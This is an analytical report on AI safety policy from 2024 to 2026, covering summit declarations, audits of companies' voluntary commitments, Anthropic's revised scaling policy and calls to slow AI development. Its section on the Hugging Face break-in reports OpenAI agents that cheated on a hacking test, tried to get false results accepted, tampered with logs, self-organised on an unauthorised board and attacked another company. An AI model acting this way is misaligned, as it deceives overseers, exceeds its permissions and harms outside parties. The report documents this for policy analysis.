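The US delegation opposed global governance of AI. Its leader, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, rejected centralised oversight and encouraged countries to build on American technology. He argued that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic for any country.

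Altman's proposal was therefore unlikely to succeed soon, since only governments can create an agency with powers of inspection, and the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, opposed one. Supporting the proposal also required nothing of OpenAI for the time being. The comparison with the IAEA is limited too, because nuclear inspectors track scarce physical material, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. AI inspectors would probably have to monitor chips and data centres, which are easier to find than copied weights.

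Hassabis's reply was a fair description of his position, though every other head of a leading developer could give the same answer.

### What governments and companies agreed

The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, covers seven subjects, including access to computing resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. Its section on "secure and trusted AI" supports security, appropriate policy frameworks and "industry-led voluntary measures". The word "safety" does not appear in the declaration, although the Paris declaration had called for AI to be safe.

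| | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements of the declaration | 61 countries and regional blocs | 88 countries and organisations at first, later 91 |
| United States | Refused | Endorsed |
| Britain | Refused | Endorsed |
| China | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Investment announced by the host | More than €109 billion in France | More than $200 billion expected in India |
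| New joint pledge by frontier developers | None on severe risks | Publish data on how people use AI; improve tests in more languages and cultures |

The later total of 91 comes from Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. The United States could endorse the New Delhi declaration more easily than the Paris one because its measures were voluntary and its wording stressed national sovereignty. Britain also endorsed it, though it contains little on global governance or national security, the two subjects Britain thought the Paris declaration had handled inadequately.

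Companies made a separate set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen took part alongside global ones, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The companies promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultural settings.

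Both promises would help outsiders, although they could check a company's claims much better with the underlying usage records than with summaries the company chooses. Models perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data, so a test in English is little evidence of how well a model works for a user in rural India. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) credits the promise on languages to years of research and advocacy.

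Neither promise covers what a company should do if its model turns out to be dangerous, the main subject in Seoul. Russell saw any commitments at all as a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that participants had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this appeared in the official outcome.

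### How forums frame the disagreement

The choice of speakers and venues affected how the disagreement looked from outside. In Paris, company heads and national leaders spoke in the Grand Palais, while frontier risks came up mainly at some of the roughly 100 side events. Industry and investors were looking for business, while the other participants seemed to be having "an entirely separate, although very lively, summit", according to CSIS. Transformer reports that the summit's chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, had dismissed existential risks as "science fiction". In its *AI Action Summit Report*, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, called Bengio's report "somewhat out of kilter" with the organisers' more pragmatic approach.

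Views on AI at the Paris summit were more mixed than the main programme may have suggested. Neither Amodei's written statement nor Leslie's complaints about present-day harm fit a simple division between optimistic companies and fearful academics. Many companies had published the safety frameworks they had promised in Seoul, but according to CSIS none presented its framework at the event. They used the stage to present new products instead.

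The setting also influences how much a chief executive can explain. Amodei named similar dangers in New Delhi and in his essay, but only the essay had room for his reasons for not slowing down, which academics most need to examine. Business may also have mattered, since executives with commercial interests in India have reasons to reassure the host. During the New Delhi summit, Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru and described India as its second-largest market, and OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of an Indian company's new data-centre unit. But Altman called for urgent regulation in the same week, so commercial interests did not keep the subject off the main stage entirely.

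Governments bear much of the responsibility for the change of subject, because they set the agenda and wanted investment. They also had legitimate reasons to broaden the agenda. Most countries have no frontier developer and need affordable access to AI more than they need a say in how OpenAI tests its models. The Paris summit gave labour leaders a platform to discuss job losses, whereas the organisers of the Bletchley Park summit had been criticised for leaving workers out. But the change also meant that developers faced little public questioning about whether their safety frameworks were adequate.

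The Singapore meetings brought together researchers instead of chief executives. The researchers worked on a shared draft and had no investments to announce. They agreed on a good deal, but the format only partly explains this, because they were also discussing an easier subject.

After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing work at the United Nations and elsewhere. The series is continuing, however, and Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together, calls for standardised monitoring of AI's effects in the meantime. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, companies are supposed to publish their findings on AI use by the Geneva summit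 and report progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, an existing international scheme.

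## 2024 to 2026: outside checks on whether companies kept their promises

Outside the summits, academics and non-profit groups did most of the checking on companies' promises, relying largely on documents the companies chose to publish. They found wide differences between companies. By mid-2026, they had found that four leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to stop when a model became too dangerous.

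### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The White House had not defined what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. For example, they split the promise to red-team models into three indicators: tests by company staff, tests by outsiders, and coverage of every danger the White House had listed.

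A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about one in four. They resolved these disagreements with their co-authors and attributed many of them to the vague wording of the commitments.

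The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. The gap may partly reflect how many staff large developers can assign to writing such documents.

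Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 23%. That figure is generous because Palantir received all three points by default, since to the researchers' knowledge it builds no frontier models. With no points for Palantir, the average falls to 17%, the figure Wang and colleagues give in their summary. Ten other companies earned no points. Companies have good reason to keep some defences secret, since a full description could help a thief. But at least one developer had published enough to earn each of the three points, so the others could probably disclose more than they did.

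Default points also raised the highest average, which was 92% for identifying AI-made content. Half of the companies received these points because they had no model that produced sound or images, and the other half averaged 84%.

### How OpenAI earned 25 points out of 30

| Commitment | Points | Example of what earned or lost a point |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | Tests covered all the dangers on the White House list |
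| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | An agreement gave the US AI Safety Institute access to models |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | OpenAI described a system that controls staff access, but nothing on insider threats |
| Rewards for finding flaws | 2 of 2 | A bounty programme covered flaws in models |
| Identifying AI-made content | 4 of 4 | A tool estimated whether an image came from OpenAI's own image generator |
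| Public reports | 5 of 7 | The report on the o1 model gave test results but no full account of its limitations |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | OpenAI worked with child-protection groups but did not mention a trust and safety team |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | It worked on access to cancer treatment, but its public education fund was too narrow |

When a company promises public reports, it keeps the promise by publishing what it said it would. Anyone can check the o1 report for limitations, so the point OpenAI lost there reflects a real shortfall. For model weights, published information is only indirect evidence of what a company does. OpenAI earned a point for describing its access system, which the researchers did not inspect. It lost the point on insider threats because the researchers found no published evidence of a programme, although OpenAI may have had one.

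OpenAI also earned the point for advancing safety research by writing its safety framework, which is largely a plan for future behaviour. The 83% therefore measures how much evidence OpenAI had published rather than the share of promises it kept.

Companies also did not lose points for acting against a promise elsewhere. For example, Meta earned the point on protecting children because it had partnered with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, as Wang and colleagues note.

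### The Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 was much easier to check. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, including 10 of the original 16. One of the 12, xAI's, was still a draft. METR separately listed IBM, which had only summarised its existing rules, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

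The remaining six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Four of them had had nearly nine months to publish, but the UK government had added 01.AI and MiniMax to the list of signatories only days before the summit.

METR counted the same 12 companies in December 2025, its most recent count. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

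Counting companies' documents can overstate how well they kept their promises. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked each part of the Seoul promise just after the deadline and concluded that most signatories had failed to meet at least one part. It named Mistral, but also Meta and xAI, even though those two were on METR's list.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report. It called the release experimental, but within days anyone could use the model for free.

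Tulsee Doshi, who led product development for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish a report once the model was generally available. A short report appeared in mid-April, about three weeks after the release. Outside experts complained that it had too little detail to judge the risks and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

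The White House text supports the complaint better than the Seoul text does. In 2023, Google promised a report on each significant new public release, whereas the Seoul signatories set no date for reports on individual models. Google's defence depended on not counting an experimental model as a public release, a distinction that appears in neither text. A report on a model that is still changing may soon be out of date, but if a company can postpone the report by calling the model experimental, it can release the model to the public before anyone outside the company can read the test results.

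### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index covers more than the promises companies have signed. Its fourth edition, from July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven reviewers graded the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades. Six hold university posts, including Stuart Russell, Robert Trager of Oxford and Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The seventh, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode.

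| Company | Overall grade | Previous edition | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | D− | F |
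| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F | F |

Unlike Wang and colleagues, the institute also used press reports, lawsuits, independent safety tests and a questionnaire, so its reviewers could sometimes compare a company's policy with what it had done. They found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism. OpenAI said in the questionnaire that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, though California law has required such reports since January 2026. The reviewers gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

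When an earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index appeared in July 2025, Google DeepMind objected that it left out some of the company's safety work, the Guardian reported. The institute concedes much of this. It relies mainly on public information, must assume that official reports are truthful, and did not grade spending on securing model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Companies could supply some of the missing information by answering the institute's questionnaire, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

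The choice of indicators is open to a stronger objection. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Russell signed. One indicator in the information-sharing domain is whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much these two mattered.

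The grades also reflect disagreements about research, not only broken promises. Some reviewers doubted that interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, could be a main safety strategy, since detecting a problem does not prevent it. A developer can disagree with them without breaking a promise, so the index is better evidence of what these reviewers consider adequate than of whether companies are honest. It also covers evidence only up to 3 June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

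### What happened to Anthropic's promise to stop

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The safety levels in the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). This requirement applied regardless of what rivals did, except in extreme emergencies.

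Anthropic's new policy opens with "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety" and has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. The Future of Life Institute says the company went from committing to pause unilaterally to promising to consider a pause, depending on its competitors.

Other parts of the policy became more demanding. Anthropic now plans to publish risk reports and a safety roadmap, and the policy sets out how outside reviewers will examine the reports. Anthropic presented these measures as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

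Anthropic's main defence was that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) quotes the company as writing that if such a company stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company added that the industry had not reached the agreement on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. It also cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a board member defended flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

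The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises were worth anything.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy and announced the change openly, so in that sense it changed its promise rather than broke it. But competition should not have surprised Anthropic, which had already planned for the cost of a pause in its 2023 policy. A promise to stop is most useful when a company would lose its lead by stopping, and a condition about competitors removes the promise in that situation. The new text may still be more honest if Anthropic would not have stopped while its rivals continued.

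The revision is also hard to reconcile with the promise to halt that Anthropic made in Seoul. The text published by the UK government let companies adjust their approach but contained no exception for a company whose rivals kept going.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. In an earlier framework quoted by METR, Meta had said "we will stop development" if a critical risk could not be reduced. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks everywhere. That retreat cannot explain every case, since OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its requirements in response to a rival ten months before it, in April 2025.

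METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's safety policy after 3.0. Checking whether the company kept its commitments therefore requires first establishing which version applied at the time.

### The case against voluntary commitments, and the case for them

Wang and colleagues argue that a company can gain credit for a voluntary promise while changing nothing. It faces no penalty for carrying out only part of what it promised or for acting in ways that outsiders cannot verify. The White House created no system to monitor the companies or report their actions to the public.

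Companies can also judge themselves generously. Meta counted its publications about its models as sharing information, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for information beyond what a company had made public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bounty programme without specifying that it covered the company's AI systems. Vague promises make such claims easier. A promise to protect children could mean blocking abusive images or limiting young children's use of a chatbot, and a company can choose whichever it already does.

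They recommend that each commitment include a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met, fit the company's role in the industry, and require a public progress report, for example after six months. They praise Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its promises with the actions it has taken to keep them. Such a page would make omissions easier to find, but outsiders would still need access to check whether the company had taken those actions.

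But voluntary frameworks also gave legislators something to copy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The borrowing is visible in the wording. METR shows that SB 53 requires developers' frameworks to explain their capability thresholds. The EU's code of practice requires measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Neither would have been easy to write in 2022, before any developer had published a framework.

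This argument is strongest for testing and disclosure, and weaker for the promise to stop, which SB 53 leaves to each company's own framework. A developer must publish and justify major changes to that framework but doesn't need anyone's approval to make them. Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties in California and Europe, so a promise in its voluntary policy does not automatically become enforceable.

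Developers had begun to retreat from their safety pledges before governments had a lasting replacement ready, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three bills in Congress would have let a federal regulator block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but none had become law by December 2026.

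The scores do little to settle this argument because they do not show what companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 companies in Wang and colleagues' study earned the point for reporting what their models could do, but any company with a product to sell would do that anyway. A developer might improve its security partly because of the White House commitments, or only to protect an expensive asset. To find out, researchers would need records from before and after a company signed, including tests that delayed a release and warnings that managers overruled, but companies rarely publish such records.

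## June to mid-September 2026: developers call for slower progress

In January 2026, Dario Amodei thought that stopping or substantially slowing AI was untenable. In June he moved towards supporting much stricter regulation, and on 12 September he asked every frontier developer, including his own company, to slow down. The heads of several rivals agreed the same day. Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

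### Amodei asks for mandatory testing

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay, with these main elements:

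- A qualified third party tests every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner.
- The government can block or deter the release of a model if the risk is unacceptable. This power covers only the four dangers, and the law includes protections against political favouritism.
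- Either a government agency does the testing, or private organisations do it under government authorisation and inspection.
- Developers protect their models from theft, test their own security regularly and report safety incidents promptly.

Anthropic now wanted a government to be able to stop a release in advance, though in 2024 it had asked California's legislators to remove most of SB 1047's provisions for enforcement before harm occurred. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have missed the worst of them. Citing Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework, he wrote that when a company fixes a list of requirements early, the ones that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. Anthropic had therefore supported transparency laws first,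 in California, New York and Illinois.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability could threaten banks and critical infrastructure, convinced him that transparency alone was no longer enough. He thought biological risks might soon follow, and serious risks from autonomous AI not long after.

This is the "if-then" reasoning that Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues had recommended in 2023. But Amodei's warning about fixed lists also applies to his own list of four dangers. Limiting the government's power to those dangers protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also leave a regulator unable to block a model over a danger that nobody had foreseen. The list also omits bias, fraud and harm to users' mental health.

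Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that the proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. It also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its lead, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing.

A gap in the proposal became obvious within weeks. A rule about releases mainly affects finished products, but a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research, and a model can do damage during testing.

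### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a very difficult test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. However, about 1,200 found one another on a message board that one agent had created without permission, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). When the board's creator began to run out of computing budget, it handed its work to an agent with more. That agent assigned jobs to the rest, and the group developed its own management rules.

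OpenAI let outsiders investigate agents' behavior at its premises, a total of six days' work that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their false results, and also tried to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

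This was a large and well-organised case of reward hacking, one of the five kinds of failure that Amodei and his co-authors had described in 2016 with their office-cleaning robot. The agents' apparent motive was a better score, which makes the incident look less like a rebellion than some headlines suggested. That is not very reassuring, because they still attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test, and an agent can harm people without being hostile to them.

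The three investigators had six days, too little time to read 70,000 messages and files closely, so they probably relied on samples and searches for much of the material. They also had to infer the agents' motive largely from what the agents wrote, which may not fully explain what the agents did. OpenAI redacted parts of the report, but Wijk and colleagues stated that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

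### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Also in July, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,386 signatures by 19 September. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society might need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and nobody had the technical or political means to slow everyone down together.

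They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those means. They did not ask for a pause or an immediate slowdown, and they did not describe the tools they had in mind. These would probably have to include an agreed measure of how fast AI is advancing and a way to detect a company or country that secretly trains a more powerful model, because without them nobody could tell whether a rival was keeping to an agreement.

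The letter's request was modest enough for people with different aims to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had also signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, wrote in a personal comment that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, was more cautious. He signed because the letter helped make the "possible need" for coordination widely known, and he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms for it before the government got involved. Sutskever thought the plan would work only if countries carried it out together, and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

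Thirteen current and former employees published the "Right to Warn" letter in 2024, and the four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. Two years later, heads of research signed the new letter alongside their staff. It was easier for them to sign because its signers were asking the government for help, whereas the 2024 signers had asked companies to give up some of their power over employees. Even so, more than a thousand people who build these systems had now said publicly that AI might advance faster than people can control it, which makes it harder to dismiss the worry as one that only outsiders hold.

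### Amodei's reasons for slowing down

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards, and that Altman had told employees the company was considering slower development.

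A few days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and companies also had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up.

His first reason was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, this could exceed people's ability to understand and control the systems. His evidence came from accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic, which outsiders largely had to take on trust.

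The second reason was the Hugging Face break-in. The damage had been small, but Amodei thought that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months, such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though he gave no calculation to support this. He argued that the break-in was not OpenAI's problem alone and that every developer should act as if it had happened to them, since less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

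### The three steps

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He did not propose to halt training. A company that works at half speed for two years reaches a given level of capability a year late, the same delay as if it had stopped for a year. Slowing down lets it keep producing better models to study and sell in the meantime, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether it had slowed down than whether it had stopped training.

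His plan had three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives a team from an organisation such as METR continuing, employee-like access. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". They need government support for this, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
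3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it would be to check that everyone complied.

Only the first step bound Anthropic. The company committed to it immediately, without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other developers. The step also partly closed the gap in his June proposal, since evaluators inside a company can see what happens before a release. But Anthropic could fully keep its promise to admit evaluators and still advance as fast as before.

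The part of the plan that would slow companies down depended on other people. According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, because China could pull ahead if they slowed by more. Amodei thought that Chinese developers would then run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided a disaster, he thought China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

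This limit may prevent Amodei from gaining the extra year or two he wanted before models became critically dangerous. If American companies were nine months ahead, they could delay progress by nine months at most, and the rest would have to come from an agreement with Beijing or measures that held China back. In his June essay, he had asked for tighter export controls on advanced chips, which might lengthen the lead but could also make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

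Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but he thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had shown it. He found it unclear what "leading" meant, since one country might have the better model while the other had more factories, robots and engineers. He also thought the essay contradicted itself, because Amodei warned that advanced AI might escape human control but assumed that the same systems would obey the Chinese government. Bauschard added that a large American lead could alarm Beijing. A 2025 report by FP Analytics had warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

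The last point is a serious problem for Amodei's plan, because the lead is what makes the slowdown possible. A lead large enough to let American companies slow down comfortably might also be large enough to provoke China. The opposite risk remains despite Bauschard's argument, because a democracy that slowed down without regard to its rivals would be relying on their restraint.

### Would a pause in 2023 have been useful?

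Amodei explained why he was asking for slower progress three and a half years after others had. He wrote that the idea had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking. Trying to fix their alignment, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, models provided plenty of evidence of what can go wrong, so researchers could use extra time well.

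The signatories of the 2023 pause letter had wanted the time for something else as well.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Employees' letter, July 2026 | Amodei's essay, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should happen | Developers stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The US government supports work on tools for pacing | Developers improve their models more slowly |
| For how long | At least six months | Not stated | Not fixed, but even a year or two would help |
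| What the time is for | Shared safety protocols, outside audits and new regulators | Addressing new risks, better security, stronger oversight | Alignment research, safeguards and public debate |
| How outsiders would check | A public and verifiable pause | With tools that do not yet exist | Evaluators inside each company |

Amodei's argument is strongest against pausing for research. If researchers learn most from models that already show the dangerous behaviour, time gained just before those models become critical is more useful than time gained years earlier. Yann LeCun made a similar point in 2023 when he said that nobody could have designed seat belts before cars existed.

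Still, the comparison with bacteria goes too far. In 2016, Amodei and his co-authors proposed experiments on reward hacking with the much weaker systems of the time, because they thought researchers could make useful progress right away. Ten years later, agents at OpenAI cheated on a test and attacked another company in the process. This could mean researchers needed stronger models to learn from, as Amodei now argued, or that companies had put too little effort into a problem they already knew about.

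His argument is a much weaker answer to the case for building institutions. Nobody needs a deceptive model to train auditors, require companies to report incidents, or register large computing facilities. This work takes years, and Amodei's plan depends on it. His June proposal requires qualified testers and an authority to supervise them, and his first step in September requires enough independent experts to staff every frontier developer. If governments and companies had started this work in 2023, more of it would probably have been ready.

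Amodei would presumably reply, as he did in June, that rules written before the evidence tend to target the wrong things. That is a good reason not to fix detailed safety requirements too early, but a weaker reason to delay audits and incident reports, which are ways of finding out which dangers are real. Supporters of the pause also face an objection, because six months would have been too short to create a working regulator, and companies might have spent the time preparing larger training runs to start the day the pause ended.

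### Replies from companies and governments

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and writing that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-like access. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he later said progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. On this description, the slowdown is a side effect of doing more safety work, so a company could satisfy the call for slower progress by adding checks, without agreeing to limit capabilities.

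OpenAI had gone further in a post by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, a few days before Amodei's essay. Lehane supported mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessments and incident reports. He also wanted shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, and international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". In 2024, the company had opposed SB 1047 and backed federal bills that would have required little of it. It still wanted a federal framework, but now one that would give it substantial duties.

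Demis Hassabis wrote that the details of Amodei's plan needed refining but that the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). This was consistent with his support at Davos in January for a somewhat slower pace if countries could coordinate it.

Gibson reported that Musk posted "Dario is right" and repeated his view that artificial general intelligence is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter less than four months before he announced xAI. Isaac (2026) noted in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Musk's company SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had been increasing its spending on AI. His agreement is therefore weak evidence that he would slow down.

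Many more companies expressed agreement than made commitments. On 16 September, the Associated Press reviewed the companies' positions in an article published by ABC News and named only Anthropic and OpenAI as having promised to admit embedded evaluators.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown, but senior people at his company had signed the employees' letter. One of them, Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in his comment that AI was advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for". His comment suggests that Meta's scientists and its chief executive saw the danger differently, although a person can consistently want governments to develop the means of slowing down while opposing their use now.

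Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, spoke at the same San Francisco conference as Amodei on 15 September and argued against slowing down. "Run as fast as you can," he said, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Developers train their models on Nvidia's chips, so slower development could reduce the company's sales. This gives Huang an interest in speed that is at least as clear as Anthropic's interest in rules that suit it.

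President Donald Trump did not share the executives' alarm, blaming "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI, The Times of Israel reported. His position mattered more than any single company's reply because the second and third steps of Amodei's plan needed the US government. But Amodei wrote that he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. A government that accepts this premise could conclude either that American companies should use their lead to be careful or that they should make it as large as possible.

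The plan also required cooperation from China's government. Amodei acknowledged that getting it would be hard, but said "we owe it to humanity to try".

### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

*Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a Conversation article republished by EconoTimes, asked whether the companies wanted a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". The suspicion had an obvious basis, since Anthropic was ahead when it was asking everyone to slow down.

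David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, made the fullest version of this charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believed that Amodei was sincere, agreed with him that commercial competition made the risks worse, and thought all three steps could be good ideas in principle. But Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. In his view, every part of the plan benefited Anthropic, which wanted the government to make its rivals do the testing and audits that Anthropic already did.

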